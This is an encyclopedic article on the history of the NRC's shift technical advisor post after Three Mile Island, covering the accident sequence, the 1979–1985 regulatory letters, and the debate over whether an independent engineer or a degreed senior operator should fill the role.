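# The shift technical advisor: an independent engineer in the nuclear control room after Three Mile Island

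## What went wrong at Three Mile Island and the advisor the regulator required

A shift technical advisor (STA) is an on-duty member of a nuclear power plant's staff who diagnoses what is happening in the reactor when something abnormal occurs and advises the supervisor in charge. The advisor was originally meant to be an engineer who was independent of the crew and did not operate the controls or give orders. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, created the post in 1979, after operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania failed for more than two hours to recognize a leak and the reactor core overheated.

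In 1985 the NRC said it preferred a licensed operator who also serves as the advisor, and it has since approved a control room with no advisor. The post was meant to address the problem that a crew under pressure can settle on a wrong explanation and all act on it. Officers in military centres who judge whether a missile warning is real face the same problem, with far less time.

### A reactor and its crew

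The damaged reactor, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, was a pressurized water reactor. In this design, pumps push water through the core under enough pressure to keep it liquid far above its normal boiling point. The hot water flows on to the steam generators, where it passes its heat through metal tubes to a separate supply of water, the feedwater, which boils into steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer is attached to the reactor's own loop and holds water at the bottom and a cushion of steam on top. Operators use it to control the pressure, and in 1979 they also used its water level to judge how much water the whole loop held. A relief valve at the top opens if the pressure climbs too high. Shutting down the reactor stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and giving off heat, so the core needs cooling long after the shutdown.

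Reactor operators, who hold an NRC licence, work the controls. A senior reactor operator (SRO) holds a further licence to direct them, and the SRO in charge of the plant during a shift is the shift supervisor. Auxiliary operators work elsewhere in the plant. According to the NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979), the NRC staff wanted each shift at a one-reactor station to have at least one SRO, two reactor operators and two auxiliary operators. The staff did not insist that the SRO and both reactor operators stay in the control room at all times. None of these jobs required an engineering degree.

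### The morning of 28 March 1979

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), reconstructed the first hours in detail.

At 36 seconds past four in the morning, the pumps that feed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's loop rose, the relief valve opened about three seconds later, and the reactor shut down automatically eight seconds after the pumps stopped. Up to this point the plant had responded as designed. The emergency feedwater pumps also started, but the valves on both of their lines were closed, and nobody in the control room noticed for eight minutes.

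Thirteen seconds in, the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. The valve's light on the control panel still went out, because it showed only whether the valve's opening mechanism had electric power, and that power had gone off. The operators took this to mean the valve was closed. Over the first 100 minutes, the loop lost about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of its capacity, through the open valve and a drain line called the let-down system.

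The water-level reading then misled the operators. Because the pressurizer had a hole at the top, water surged up into it while the loop as a whole was emptying, so the level rose as the pressure fell. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced roughly 1,000 gallons a minute into the loop. The operators saw the rising level and concluded that the loop was getting too full. They had been trained to keep the pressurizer from filling completely with water, because without the steam cushion they would lose their normal control of the pressure. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, the operator Edward Frederick shut one of them down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. In the commission's view, the crew should have recognized from the falling pressure and steady coolant temperature that the reactor was losing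 its coolant.

Another clue was that the pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot, as it would be if steam were rushing through it. The crew had a reason to dismiss this, because they believed a valve had been leaking slightly for some time and were used to a warm pipe. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of around 230 degrees Fahrenheit, but the recorded data went up to 285.

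After about an hour, the main coolant pumps began to shake badly. The crew shut off two at 5:14 and the other two 27 minutes later, which ended the forced flow of water through the core.

By then the control room also had a technical outsider, George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support for Unit 2, who had arrived at about 4:45. He saw that the pressurizer level was off the top of the scale while the pressure was low. He told the commission that this was very unusual, because the two had always moved together before. Kunder had noticed the right anomaly, but the valve stayed open for another hour and a half.

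At 6:22 the operators closed the block valve, a backup valve in the same line, and the leak stopped. In the usual account, Brian Mehler, a shift supervisor arriving for the next shift, looked at the readings, suspected the relief valve and asked for the block valve to be shut. Frederick told the commission that the suggestion came from an incoming shift supervisor, but he also testified that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do. The episode therefore supports the idea that a newcomer can see what a crew has missed, but less strongly than the usual account implies. A newcomer can also miss the problem, as Kunder did during his hour and a half in the same room.

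Stopping the leak did not refill the loop. The top of the core was probably out of the water by 6:15, and the operators did not restore full emergency flow for almost another hour. Later examinations showed that about half the core had melted, although the public received only small doses of radiation.

People in the control room misread more than the valve that day. About ten hours into the accident, hydrogen burned inside the containment building and raised the pressure there by 28 pounds per square inch. The plant staff attributed the spike to electrical problems, a relief valve opening and other causes, according to a memorandum by Harold Denton (1979), head of the NRC's reactor office, in *Resumption of Licensing Reviews for Nuclear Power Plants*.

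The operators don't deserve all the blame. The engineers who calculated how the plant would respond to a loss of feedwater assumed that the relief valve would stay shut. That was the cautious choice for design because it gave the highest pressure. But the people who wrote the emergency procedure used the same analysis, so the procedure never mentioned that the valve would open, when it should close again, or that someone should check. NRC staff admitted in the *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Status Report and Short-Term Recommendations* (1979) that before the accident they had never reviewed plant procedures against the way a plant should actually respond.

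### What the task force asked for in July 1979

The July report, NUREG-0578, came from a task force of engineers and scientists that the NRC's reactor office had formed in May. They voted on their recommendations one at a time and ended up with 23 requirements. They concluded that the most important lesson of the accident was the need to run plants more reliably.

One requirement concerned the shift supervisor. The NRC task force wrote that early in the accident the supervisor had apparently become involved in a particular set of manipulations at one part of the control console, and had later left the control room to deal with a problem elsewhere in the plant. The supervisor was acting as an operator instead of a commander, whose job is to keep an overview, make decisions and give directions. The task force wanted supervisors to stay in the control room during an accident and avoid getting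 absorbed in any single operation, and utilities to relieve them of chores such as overtime scheduling and meal money.

It did not think that better command would be enough. Having looked at the general state of operator training, the task force concluded that the control room also needed more technical and analytical ability, in someone whose concern was the safety of the plant. It weighed four ways of supplying that ability:

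1. more engineering training for operators and SROs;
2. an additional person on every shift with a scientific or engineering education and specific training in the plant;
3. engineers elsewhere in the plant's organization whom the control room could call on for help;
4. computers and displays that make diagnosis easier.

The task force found on-call help unacceptable because it expected an advisor to be most valuable during the early reaction to an event. It liked training and better displays, and expected the NRC to pursue both in the long term. But it thought neither would provide the "dedicated safety monitor" it had in mind, so the remaining option was to add a person.

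Each plant had to have a shift technical advisor (STA) on shift, with a bachelor's degree or the equivalent in science or engineering, and with training in the plant's design and layout, its instruments and controls, and its behaviour during accidents and other upsets. A utility could choose to have its advisors trained or licensed as operators, but while on duty as the STA they were to have no responsibility for working the controls or commanding operations. An advisor with no operating post on the shift is called a dedicated STA. One advisor could serve several reactors at the same site if qualified for all of them.

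The advisor reported to the shift supervisor and had no authority over anyone. During an event, the supervisor could send the advisor out of the control room to work from a separate technical support centre or to act as a go-between with the engineers there. From the beginning, an advisor who had the right answer still had to persuade the supervisor, and might have to do so from outside the control room.

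When the plant was running normally, as it was on nearly all days, the STA was to do engineering work on safety. This meant reviewing the plant's record of equipment failures and operating errors, reading incident reports from similar plants and passing on the lessons, and evaluating the emergency procedures. The task force hoped that rotating engineers through the job would also narrow the gap it had seen at some utilities between the engineering and operations departments.

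An earlier incident gave a strong reason to combine this work with the emergency role. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency water as the pressurizer level rose. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, and the core was not damaged. According to the Kemeny Commission, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had pressed for a warning to other utilities, but none went out before the Three Mile Island accident. An advisor who had read about Davis-Besse would have had a fair chance of recognizing what was happening at Three Mile Island.

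### The letters of autumn 1979

The requirement met resistance at once. The head of the task force, Roger Mattson, presented all 23 recommendations to the NRC's outside safety advisers at a 1979 meeting, and according to the NRC's notes, every question was about the STA. In August, Donald Knuth (1979), president of KMC, Inc., wrote to Denton twice about the requirement, having promised to propose other ways to meet the task force's objectives.

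The outside advisers on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed "completely" that the control room needed someone with analytical ability during abnormal events, and that the site needed engineers to review its operating experience (*Short-Term Recommendations of TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force*, letter of 13 August 1979). But they doubted that the industry could find enough qualified people who wanted to work shifts, and asked the NRC to consider alternatives.

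Denton compromised by letting utilities propose alternatives to the STA, though it remained the preferable method in the short term. The task force wrote a statement of what any alternative would have to achieve. The NRC (1979) sent this statement to the operating plants on 13 September and gave them 30 days to commit themselves. The statement is the fullest account of what the staff thought an advisor was for, and it divides the job into two functions, accident assessment and the assessment of operating experience.

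Accident assessment means working out, during an event, what is happening and what must be done immediately. For this, at least one person in the control room needed college-level mathematics, reactor physics, chemistry and materials, heat transfer and fluid mechanics, and electrical engineering, about 60 semester hours in total. The staff estimated that a licensed SRO could learn this material in as little as two years, but that hiring a graduate would be quicker. The same person also needed training in unusual situations, including several equipment failures and operator errors at once. The staff did not want this training confined to written procedures or set scenarios, because they believed real accidents always involve something unexpected. The training could take up to a year for someone new to accident analysis. The advisor's training was to leave the operators' quick, procedural reactions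 unchanged.

Besides knowledge, the statement called for "detachment from operations", because normally only three operators, and sometimes fewer, would be in the control room when something went wrong. All three would be busy working the controls and supervising the work, so a fourth person was needed to stand back, think and watch over the safety of the plant.

The staff argued against simply educating the senior reactor operators better for the same reason. According to an enclosure to Denton's memorandum, the "debilitating feature" of that plan was that the senior operator would be busy directing others or taking action and would have too little time or perspective to assess the plant.

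The advisor needed some independence from power production, so that commercial pressure would not influence safety judgments. The staff did not want complete independence, because nobody should dilute the authority of the person in command during an accident. The advisor had to be able to reach the control room within ten minutes, and preferably immediately.

Assessing operating experience required different people, or at least people with enough time to do it. The staff wanted graduate engineers who had experience across mechanical, electrical and fluid systems, could get advice on human factors, and had safety review as their main responsibility. The staff accepted that a utility could give this work to a separate day-shift group, provided it made sure that what the group learned reached the person who would assess accidents.

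After regional seminars in late September, the NRC explained the requirements further in a letter of 30 October, *Discussion of Lessons Learned Short Term Requirements* (1979). The letter and its enclosure loosened some conditions on the STA and tightened others. The NRC still preferred that the same people do both jobs. It now considered independence from the plant's operations staff desirable but unnecessary, provided that the job description and the person made the commitment to safety clear. It ruled out giving the job to the shift supervisor's immediate superior, which the August statement had left open. It also let the advisor stay on duty for longer than one shift, and therefore sleep on site, as long as he or she could reach the control room within ten minutes of a call.

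That last concession produced the on-call STA, who works or sleeps elsewhere on the site and comes when the control room calls. It is hard to reconcile with the July report, in which the task force had rejected on-call help because the first minutes were so important. Within ten minutes of the feedwater pumps stopping at Three Mile Island, the crew had throttled the emergency cooling. An on-call advisor arriving then would still have had time to save the core, but would have had to talk the crew out of a diagnosis they had already made.

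### From a letter to a legal requirement

Plants had to have an STA on duty by 1 January 1980 but had until 1 January 1981 to complete the advisors' training, so for the first year an advisor could be on shift without having finished it. The first deadline came less than six months after the task force published the idea, and the schedule in the July report still listed the post as "shift safety engineer".

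*NUREG-0737*, a November 1980 letter from the NRC's Darrell Eisenhut to the utilities, collected the post-accident requirements that the commissioners had approved. In item I.A.1.1, Eisenhut confirmed the previous autumn's requirements for the STA. Whenever the reactor was running or still hot, each shift needed an STA in addition to the licensed operators. The utilities also had to describe their training programmes and their long-term plans for the post, including any plans to phase it out.

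The NRC made these commitments binding plant by plant, through orders to individual utilities and through technical specifications, the operating conditions attached to each plant's licence. The NRC's *Task I.A* records that the staff also considered a general rule requiring STAs on shift when it drafted new staffing regulations. But the rule that the commissioners approved in April 1983 concerned licensed operators, and the staff addressed shift crews' qualifications in a separate draft policy statement.

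### Was the post meant to last?

The NRC later described the dedicated STA as an interim measure, which made it easier to give the job to a licensed operator. The documents of 1979 and 1980 mostly support that description, though the idea took a few months to form.

In July 1979 it was unclear whether the STA was meant to be temporary. The task force listed it among its short-term actions, but also called for more definitive qualification and training criteria for STAs "over the long term" and expected lasting benefits for plant management. It even suggested that the NRC might one day license STAs, which suggests a permanent role. By August the staff were more explicit that the STA was a stopgap. They wrote that better control rooms and better-trained operators were necessary but would take years, and that the STA was a way to improve the crews immediately.

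In its final report in October, the task force wrote that plants needed an STA until the NRC had upgraded its requirements for the staffing and qualifications of shift crews and for the design of control rooms. It proposed that within five years shift supervisors should have a bachelor's degree or its equivalent, and that SROs should have the technical education and accident training then expected of the STA. Thirteen months later Eisenhut told the utilities that the post might no longer be needed once supervisors and SROs were better qualified and control rooms were better designed, although the NRC had not yet decided how much improvement would be enough.

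So the later description is accurate from October 1979 onward. But the staff had given two reasons for adding an engineer to the shift: the crew did not know enough about how a reactor behaves in an accident, and nobody in the control room had time to stand back and assess what was happening. Degrees, training and good displays address the lack of knowledge, but a supervisor with an engineering degree is still busy directing operators during an accident. The staff had treated that as the decisive objection in August. The October report did include staffing among the things to improve, but the two conditions in Eisenhut's letter, better-qualified people and better control rooms, could both be met without freeing anyone on the shift to assess the accident.

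## The case for an engineer who stands outside the crew

People who favour a separate engineer would still want one even if a supervisor with an engineering degree had nothing to do in an emergency except think. The supervisor would have helped to form the crew's first explanation of the event, and people rarely notice that their own explanation is wrong. A dedicated STA has a better chance of noticing. This advantage is usually called "fresh eyes", a phrase that appears in the NRC's *Preliminary Special Study Report on Human Performance in Operating Events* (1992), a review of plant events from 1990 to 1992.

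### Why a wrong diagnosis is hard to notice

The psychologist James Reason set out the reasoning in *Human Error* (1990), where he distinguished slips from mistakes. An operator makes a slip when he means to close one valve but closes the one next to it. He makes a mistake when he closes the valve he meant to close, but chose it because he misunderstood what the plant needed.

An operator can detect a slip by comparing what happened with what he intended, but after a mistake the two match. When the Three Mile Island crew cut the emergency cooling, the flow fell as they wanted. To discover the error, they would have had to question the belief behind the action, using the same instruments that had led them to that belief.

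A crew can reach a wrong diagnosis because it fits most of the evidence, and they can blame a faulty gauge for the one reading that doesn't fit. Psychologists call this fixation, and colleagues working from the same explanation are poorly placed to break it.

Research on pilots supports the first half of the argument. *Perspectives on Human Error*, by David Woods and Richard Cook, describes studies in which pilots fairly often misread an instrument or operated the wrong control, but often caught the error before it did harm. The best-known evidence on reactor crews comes from Woods's work in the early 1980s at the research centre of Westinghouse, the reactor manufacturer.

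Woods was testing displays that gathered a control room's most important safety readings in one place. The NRC wanted control rooms to have such a display after Three Mile Island, and Westinghouse was developing one to sell. *Evaluation of safety-parameter display concepts*, a report for the electric utilities' research institute, EPRI, describes the study's basic design. Licensed operators who had come to a simulator for retraining worked through seven simulated accidents in a trial of two prototype displays.

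*Meeting Summary, Westinghouse Report WCAP-10170, Emergency Response Facility Design and V&V Process* (Dick, 1983) reproduces Woods's summary of the results. Five crews had one prototype and three had the other. Woods charted each crew's decisions through four stages: detecting a problem, interpreting it, acting on it, and checking whether the action had worked. The crews had no trouble detecting the first equipment failure but struggled later, when there was a second failure or they made an error. Woods linked these difficulties to poor feedback about how their actions were affecting the plant.

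Operators who misidentified the state of the plant generally failed to correct themselves before the test ended. When someone did correct an error, it was generally the instructor, or the correction took a relatively long time, up to eight minutes.

The 1983 summary is good evidence that crews can stay wrong for a long time. Reason's contrast between slips and misdiagnoses may well be real, but the summary doesn't show it, because crews mostly failed to correct either misdiagnoses or errors in carrying out actions. Reason relied on a larger set of simulator runs that Woods published in 1984, in which crews caught many of their slips and none of their misdiagnoses.

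An instructor also has an advantage over an STA, because the instructor knows which failure the simulator is running. An STA who walks into a real control room has to work it out from the same panels as everyone else. Woods also didn't compare crews with and without an independent engineer. He made no statistical comparison of crews with and without a display either, because the retraining programme limited what he could set up and the crews' strategies varied too much.

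The study also contains some evidence for a rival remedy, a better display. Some operators used a prototype display to discover that the steam generator they suspected of leaking didn't match their diagnosis. In another run, one operator misread a gauge's scale and reported that the leaking generator was empty, and a colleague saw on the display that it wasn't. So a crew can sometimes catch its own error, including a wrong diagnosis, if the display shows clearly enough that something doesn't fit. Woods didn't count errors that crews corrected with the Westinghouse display, which makes the crews' record of self-correction look worse than it was. But his employer had an interest in showing that the display worked.

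Richard Pew and two colleagues reached a similar view of the problem in 1981 after studying operators' decisions in four recent events. *Westinghouse Technical Support Complex Design and V&V Process* (Werner, 1985) summarizes their study. A panel of experts judged how far proposed improvements, including changes in staffing, would have helped with particular decisions. Pew's team concluded that time pressure contributed appreciably to the failures and that more training alone could not prepare operators for every situation. They wanted plants to put more effort into catching errors as they happened. An advocate of the STA could accept these conclusions, but Pew's team favoured a combination of improvements, possibly built around a computerized support system.

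### Oyster Creek

Five weeks after Three Mile Island, a crew at the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey took a series of deliberate actions that nearly uncovered the reactor core.

Oyster Creek was a boiling water reactor, in which water boils inside the reactor vessel. The core stood inside a metal cylinder called the shroud. Water collected in the annulus, the ring-shaped space outside the shroud, and reached the core through five loops of pipe, each with its own pump and discharge valve.

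According to the NRC's *Indication of Low Water Level in the Oyster Creek Reactor* (1979), the event of 2 May began when a technician testing switches caused a false high-pressure signal. The reactor shut down automatically. One transformer was out of service for inspection, so two of the three feedwater pumps lost power when the turbine tripped 13 seconds later. The third pump also stopped and would not restart. An operator closed the main steam lines to save water and then turned on an isolation condenser, which condenses steam from the reactor and returns the water to the annulus.

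At about the same time, the operators closed the valves on two of the five loops. They were following a standing order that nobody had updated after a plant modification made it obsolete. A third valve was already closed because its pump was out of service. The crew apparently closed the last two to prepare for restarting the pumps. Water could then get from the annulus to the core only through bypass lines two inches wide.

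The gauges measuring the annulus showed plenty of water, but those measuring inside the shroud showed the level falling and set off the lowest of the low-water alarms 172 seconds after the shutdown. About half an hour later the crew started a loop pump, but stopped it after 90 seconds because the annulus level was dropping fast. The drop was probably a good sign, since water leaving the annulus would have been flowing to the core. The alarm cleared 39 minutes after the shutdown, when the crew had a feedwater pump and a loop pump running. The plant's owner later calculated that the water had fallen to between 12 and 18 inches above the fuel, which was undamaged.

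This is the kind of error Reason had in mind. The crew closed the valves on purpose, and the gauges they were watching didn't show that this was a mistake. An engineer who had time to ask why two sets of water gauges disagreed, and a good idea of where each one took its reading, might have worked out the answer much sooner.

In one version of the Oyster Creek story, an engineering supervisor walked into the control room and saw the valve error. The NRC's notice, issued four weeks after the event, mentions no such person. It lists the valves as "noted closed" at 186 seconds, without naming who noted it. If someone in the control room did notice that early, the alarm still stayed on for another 36 minutes, and the hard part was understanding what the closed valves were doing to the core. Oyster Creek is therefore a good example of the problem, but little evidence shows that an outsider solved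 it.

Before the plant could restart, the NRC made it adopt a new safety limit requiring at least two loops to stay open whenever the reactor's lid was on. Such a rule works only after someone has identified the hazard, and the NRC staff in 1979 wanted an engineer on shift to deal with hazards that nobody had identified yet.

### Ebersole and the third person in the cockpit

By the summer of 1984, the NRC staff had drafted a policy statement that let utilities either keep a separate STA or use a dual-role STA, a senior reactor operator who also serves as the advisor. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported giving utilities this option in a letter of 14 August. Its chairman, Jesse Ebersole, added a dissent, which the NRC published along with the staff's answer (NRC, 1984).

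Ebersole was critical of the advisors that utilities had hired. He thought that some of the "new, green" STAs had probably made the combined job look attractive, and that an STA who met every requirement on paper could still be "more of a detriment than an asset" in the control room. But he objected to merging the two jobs, even if the senior operators received engineering training, because a separate point of view would be lost. He asked his colleagues to consider an air crash.

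On 13 January 1982, an Air Florida Boeing 737 took off from Washington in a snowstorm, struck the 14th Street bridge and fell into the Potomac, killing 78 people. Ice had blocked sensors in the engines, so the instruments showed more thrust than the engines were producing. Ebersole thought it "rather clear" that the "diverse perspectives" of a third party in the cockpit would have prevented the accident, though he acknowledged that the official report did not discuss the point.

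The NRC staff answered ten days later in a letter from Hugh Thompson, who ran the human factors division. They had telephoned Rudy Kapustin, who led the Air Florida investigation. He told them the investigation had concluded that a third crew member would not have prevented the accident. The investigators had not recommended larger crews, and Kapustin said that the few airlines with three-person crews had them because of union agreements.

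Thompson also cited a task force that President Reagan had appointed in March 1981 to consider whether two people could safely fly the new generation of airliners. In July, it reported that safety did not justify adding a third crew member. Jets with two-person crews had been flying in the United States since the mid-1960s, and the number of accidents had fallen over that period.

The staff had the stronger argument about the crash. Ebersole had guessed what a third person would have done, and the man who ran the investigation disagreed. The details of the accident also weaken Ebersole's case. The first officer had seen that something was wrong and had said so. The National Transportation Safety Board included among the causes the captain's failure to abandon the takeoff when he was alerted to the odd engine readings. A third person might have persuaded the captain to stop, or the captain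 might have ignored that warning too.

The task force's findings give the staff much less support. The third person it considered was a flight engineer, who watches a panel, runs systems and is as much a part of the crew as the pilots. Ebersole wanted someone with a separate view of what the crew was doing. A finding that two people can handle the work of flying an airliner is weak evidence about whether a detached observer would catch their misjudgments. The fall in accidents is even weaker evidence, because aircraft, navigation and training all changed between the mid-1960s and 1981.

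An advisor who would be too late to help in a cockpit might still have plenty of time in a control room. A crew on a takeoff run has seconds to respond to a doubt, whereas the relief valve at Three Mile Island was open for more than two hours.

Thompson conceded the main point in his last paragraph, where he wrote that the staff agreed it would be "more difficult" for a dual-role STA to have a diverse perspective. The staff thought the dual role made up for this by combining operating experience with engineering knowledge and by making the crew readier to accept the STA. Those may be good reasons for the dual role, but they don't contradict Ebersole's claim that it involves a loss, and the letter contains no estimate of how large that loss is.

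### What a second judge is worth

Engineers can quantify the value of a second person through human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to make particular errors so that a plant's risk assessment can include those errors alongside equipment failures. The NRC's standard method, from the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), bases that value on dependence, the degree to which one person's error makes the same error by a second person more likely.

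Suppose the crew misdiagnoses 5% of abnormal events, and an advisor working alone would also misdiagnose 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 5% of 5% of events, or one event in 400. But the advisor looks at the same instruments, may have had the same training, and has probably heard the crew say what they think is happening, so when the crew is wrong, the advisor is more likely than usual to be wrong too.

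The handbook has five levels of dependence. Its formulas convert N, the second person's chance of error when working alone, into that person's chance of error when the first person has already failed.

| Dependence | Advisor's chance of error, given that the crew is wrong | With N = 5% | Both wrong, as a share of all events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 5% | 0.25% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 9.75% | about 0.5% |
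| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 18.6% | about 0.9% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 52.5% | about 2.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% |

One way to read the formulas is that the advisor sometimes copies the crew's error and otherwise thinks independently. The advisor copies the error one time in 20 at low dependence, one time in seven at moderate dependence, and half the time at high dependence.

The crew would be wrong in 50 of 1,000 abnormal events. An advisor with low dependence on the crew would share the error in about five of those 50, and an advisor with high dependence in about 26. Cutting the highly dependent advisor's own error rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the shared errors only from 26 to 25, because nearly all of them come from copying the crew. This is the best argument for putting independence ahead of extra education, provided that a dual-role STA really is more dependent on the crew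 than a dedicated one.

The table counts only the events in which both the crew and the advisor are wrong. At low dependence, they would disagree in about 90 of the 1,000 events. Since they are equally accurate in this example, each would be right in about 45 of those. A supervisor who always sided with the crew, or always with the advisor, would end up with 50 wrong diagnoses. To get down to five, the supervisor has to look again whenever they disagree and decide correctly every time. Real control rooms will fall somewhere between five and 50.

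The formulas rest largely on expert judgment. Swain and Guttmann chose a few points on a scale from no dependence to complete dependence, and an analyst has to decide which point suits a given pair of people. Nobody derived the formulas from measurements of how often reactor crews and their advisors make the same mistake.

The error rates in the formulas are also uncertain. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, a companion to the handbook, acknowledged a lack of hard data on human error. Most of the handbook's estimates were extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, with uncertainty ranges based on subjective judgment. Relatively little information was available on errors in interpreting a situation or deciding what to do, the kind an STA is there to catch. The 5% in the example is only an illustration.

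In a staffing table in the final 1983 edition of the handbook, Swain and Guttmann also suggest how much credit an analyst should give each person who responds to an abnormal event. They count the STA from 15 minutes after the crew recognizes the event. They assign the STA low to moderate dependence on the others for diagnosis and major decisions, and high to complete dependence for detailed operations, where an engineer would mostly defer to the operators.

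In the worked example, low to moderate dependence means that between five and nine of the crew's 50 wrong diagnoses would also get past the advisor. That credits the advisor with a lot of independence, but the table gives the shift supervisor the same low to moderate dependence, starting at five minutes. It gives high dependence to the senior operator who works directly with the reactor operator. Under the NRC's 1984 proposal, either the supervisor or an assistant could be the dual-role STA. An analyst using the table might therefore treat one dual-role STA as about as independent as a dedicated engineer, and another as highly dependent on the crew. An engineer in a separate post would still give the analyst one more person to count.

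The 15-minute mark is a problem if the STA is meant mainly to help with the early reaction to an accident, as the NRC's task force intended in July 1979. At Three Mile Island, the crew had cut back the emergency cooling well before 15 minutes had passed.

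## The case for giving the advisor's job to a licensed operator

An independent engineer may well see that the crew's explanation is wrong, but must also know the plant well enough to argue the point and then persuade the supervisor. People who wanted to merge the two jobs thought that many of the engineers utilities had hired could do neither. They preferred a senior operator with an engineering education, who would know the plant, have the crew's respect and be able to order the right action instead of recommending it.

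### What a senior operator brings

In 1979 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) doubted that enough good engineers would agree to work shifts. By October 1982 plants had employed STAs for almost three years, and people at a meeting of the ACRS's *Subcommittee on Human Factors* (1982) thought the results were poor. Ivan Catton, a consultant to the subcommittee, had asked staff at the Ginna plant in New York what their STA did when a steam generator tube broke there that January. He said they hadn't known what to do with the man, so they had him keep track of what they were doing. Catton thought that a graduate straight out of school knew too little about how a power plant works. The Ginna account rests on one consultant's memory of a conversation, but it is believable that an advisor could meet the requirement and play no part in the diagnosis.

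Learning a particular plant takes years. Arthur Shean, the training director at Maine Yankee, told the ACRS subcommittee that a recruit there needed about five years to become a senior operator, and that the company looked for people who had already served in the merchant marine or, preferably, the nuclear navy. Shean, who had a background in mechanical engineering, said his greatest difficulty on joining the company had been relating what he knew to "the plant across the street".

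Harold Lewis, a physicist on the committee who strongly favoured merging the jobs, put less weight on experience. He pointed out that an average airline pilot goes a whole career without an engine failure, yet is there to cope with rare emergencies. Fifteen years of running a reactor without trouble may not teach anyone much about an accident, and Lewis put more faith in simulator training. He wanted at least one person who understood the plant's abnormal behaviour well enough to work out what was wrong and what to do about it. He thought such a person would also learn more from working as an operator than someone without that understanding.

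The argument about authority to act is harder for supporters of a separate engineer to answer. Ellis Merschoff, who led the drafting of the NRC's new staffing rule, told the subcommittee that it might be worthwhile for the person who can make the overall engineering decisions to be responsible for them too. For example, a supervisor who works out that a valve is open can have it closed at once.

In the previous section's example, the crew misdiagnoses 50 of 1,000 abnormal events. Suppose an engineering education cut the supervisor's errors to 30. That figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real effect. A separate advisor with low dependence on the crew could reduce errors further, but only if the supervisor handled their disagreements well. The two would disagree on about 90 events, and the supervisor would have to pick the right side in about 72% of them just to get down to 30 errors.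 A better-educated supervisor can therefore make fewer errors than one with a more independent advisor, if the second supervisor often rejects the advisor's correct diagnoses or accepts incorrect ones.

Larry Crocker of the NRC staff told the subcommittee that Canada had already considered having an STA but decided instead to make sure its shift supervisors had the same ability. A Canadian supervisor needed at least 12 years' experience and had to pass an examination beyond the one for senior operators. Supervisors did not need a degree, but Crocker had heard that more than half were graduate engineers. When a committee member asked whether such a supervisor was equivalent to an STA, Crocker said that it depended on what you thought an STA was worth, and that a good STA with about 15 years' experience as a senior operator would be comparable.

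Some of Crocker's and Merschoff's colleagues were unconvinced. Merschoff said the loss of what he called the "standback capability" was one of the major problems with the draft policy, and that the staff had not resolved it.

Two utilities had meanwhile found different ways to use senior operators as advisors. At LaSalle, a plant in Illinois, each shift had three senior operators, one of whom was also qualified as an STA. He normally worked as a senior operator, but in an accident he became the advisor and left the other two to run the plant. Duke Power trained all its senior operators as STAs and assigned some of them to the job. While on duty as STAs, they had no responsibility for operating the plant.

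Duke's advisor was a dedicated STA who held a senior operator's licence. He would have known the plant, and the crew would have had little reason to treat him as an outsider. So knowledge and acceptance are good reasons to recruit advisors from among the senior operators, but not to give the advisor an operating post on the same shift. Supporters of the merger needed either the argument about authority or a shortage of people to justify that.

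### The committee's letters

Six weeks after the subcommittee met, the full ACRS (1982) told the NRC's chairman that it strongly endorsed letting one person do both jobs and preferred this to the separate STA the NRC then required. It expected that combining a supervisor's authority and perspective with an engineer's analytical ability would work well in both normal operation and emergencies. Lewis added that Three Mile Island had revealed "more deficiencies in quality than quantity". He complained that the NRC's staffing rule would bring in more senior operators without making them better, and thought merging the two roles would be an improvement.

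The next summer the NRC staff proposed to go further by requiring every shift to have someone with both a senior operator's licence and a bachelor's degree or its equivalent by 1987. From then on, utilities would also need a plan for all their shift supervisors to have degrees. The ACRS (1983) noted that this moved away from an independent STA and agreed with the change, but it didn't accept that a degree adequately described engineering expertise. It wanted a fuller set of requirements and a separate, higher licence for shift supervisors, much like the Canadian one, and it wanted capable supervisors without degrees to keep their jobs.

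Four members, Max Carbon, Jesse Ebersole, Carlyle Michelson and Chester Siess, disagreed about who the engineer should be. They wanted an experienced senior operator who held a degree to be in the control room or available at short notice. They saw no reason this person had to be the shift supervisor, and had "some doubts" about whether it should be. In the following year's letter, only Ebersole objected to merging the jobs at all, and the other three had no separate comments attached.

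In that August 1984 letter, the ACRS (1984) still supported the merger as an option but no longer called it preferable. Lewis found this evasive. He wrote that the committee should either reaffirm its preference or reverse it, and he reaffirmed his own. The committee's stated aim was to raise the quality of the people in these posts over the long run. It assumed that higher qualifications would bring more pay and status, which would attract better candidates.

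David Ward, who had chaired the 1982 subcommittee meeting, wanted to abolish the STA eventually and require shift supervisors to have engineering degrees. He wrote that combining analytical ability with the supervisor's authority and leadership was better than expecting another engineer to act as a "back-seat driver" in an emergency. If a shift needed deeper technical help, he thought an on-site engineering organization that was always on call would provide it more effectively than one engineer.

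The phrase is unfair to a good advisor, who may notice a problem the supervisor has missed and seem a nuisance only until the supervisor checks. Ward had a stronger argument about depth of knowledge, since a group of engineers will know more than any individual. But his proposal leaves the supervisor without an advisor in the first minutes of an accident, which is why the NRC's task force had rejected on-call help in 1979.

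### The policy of October 1985

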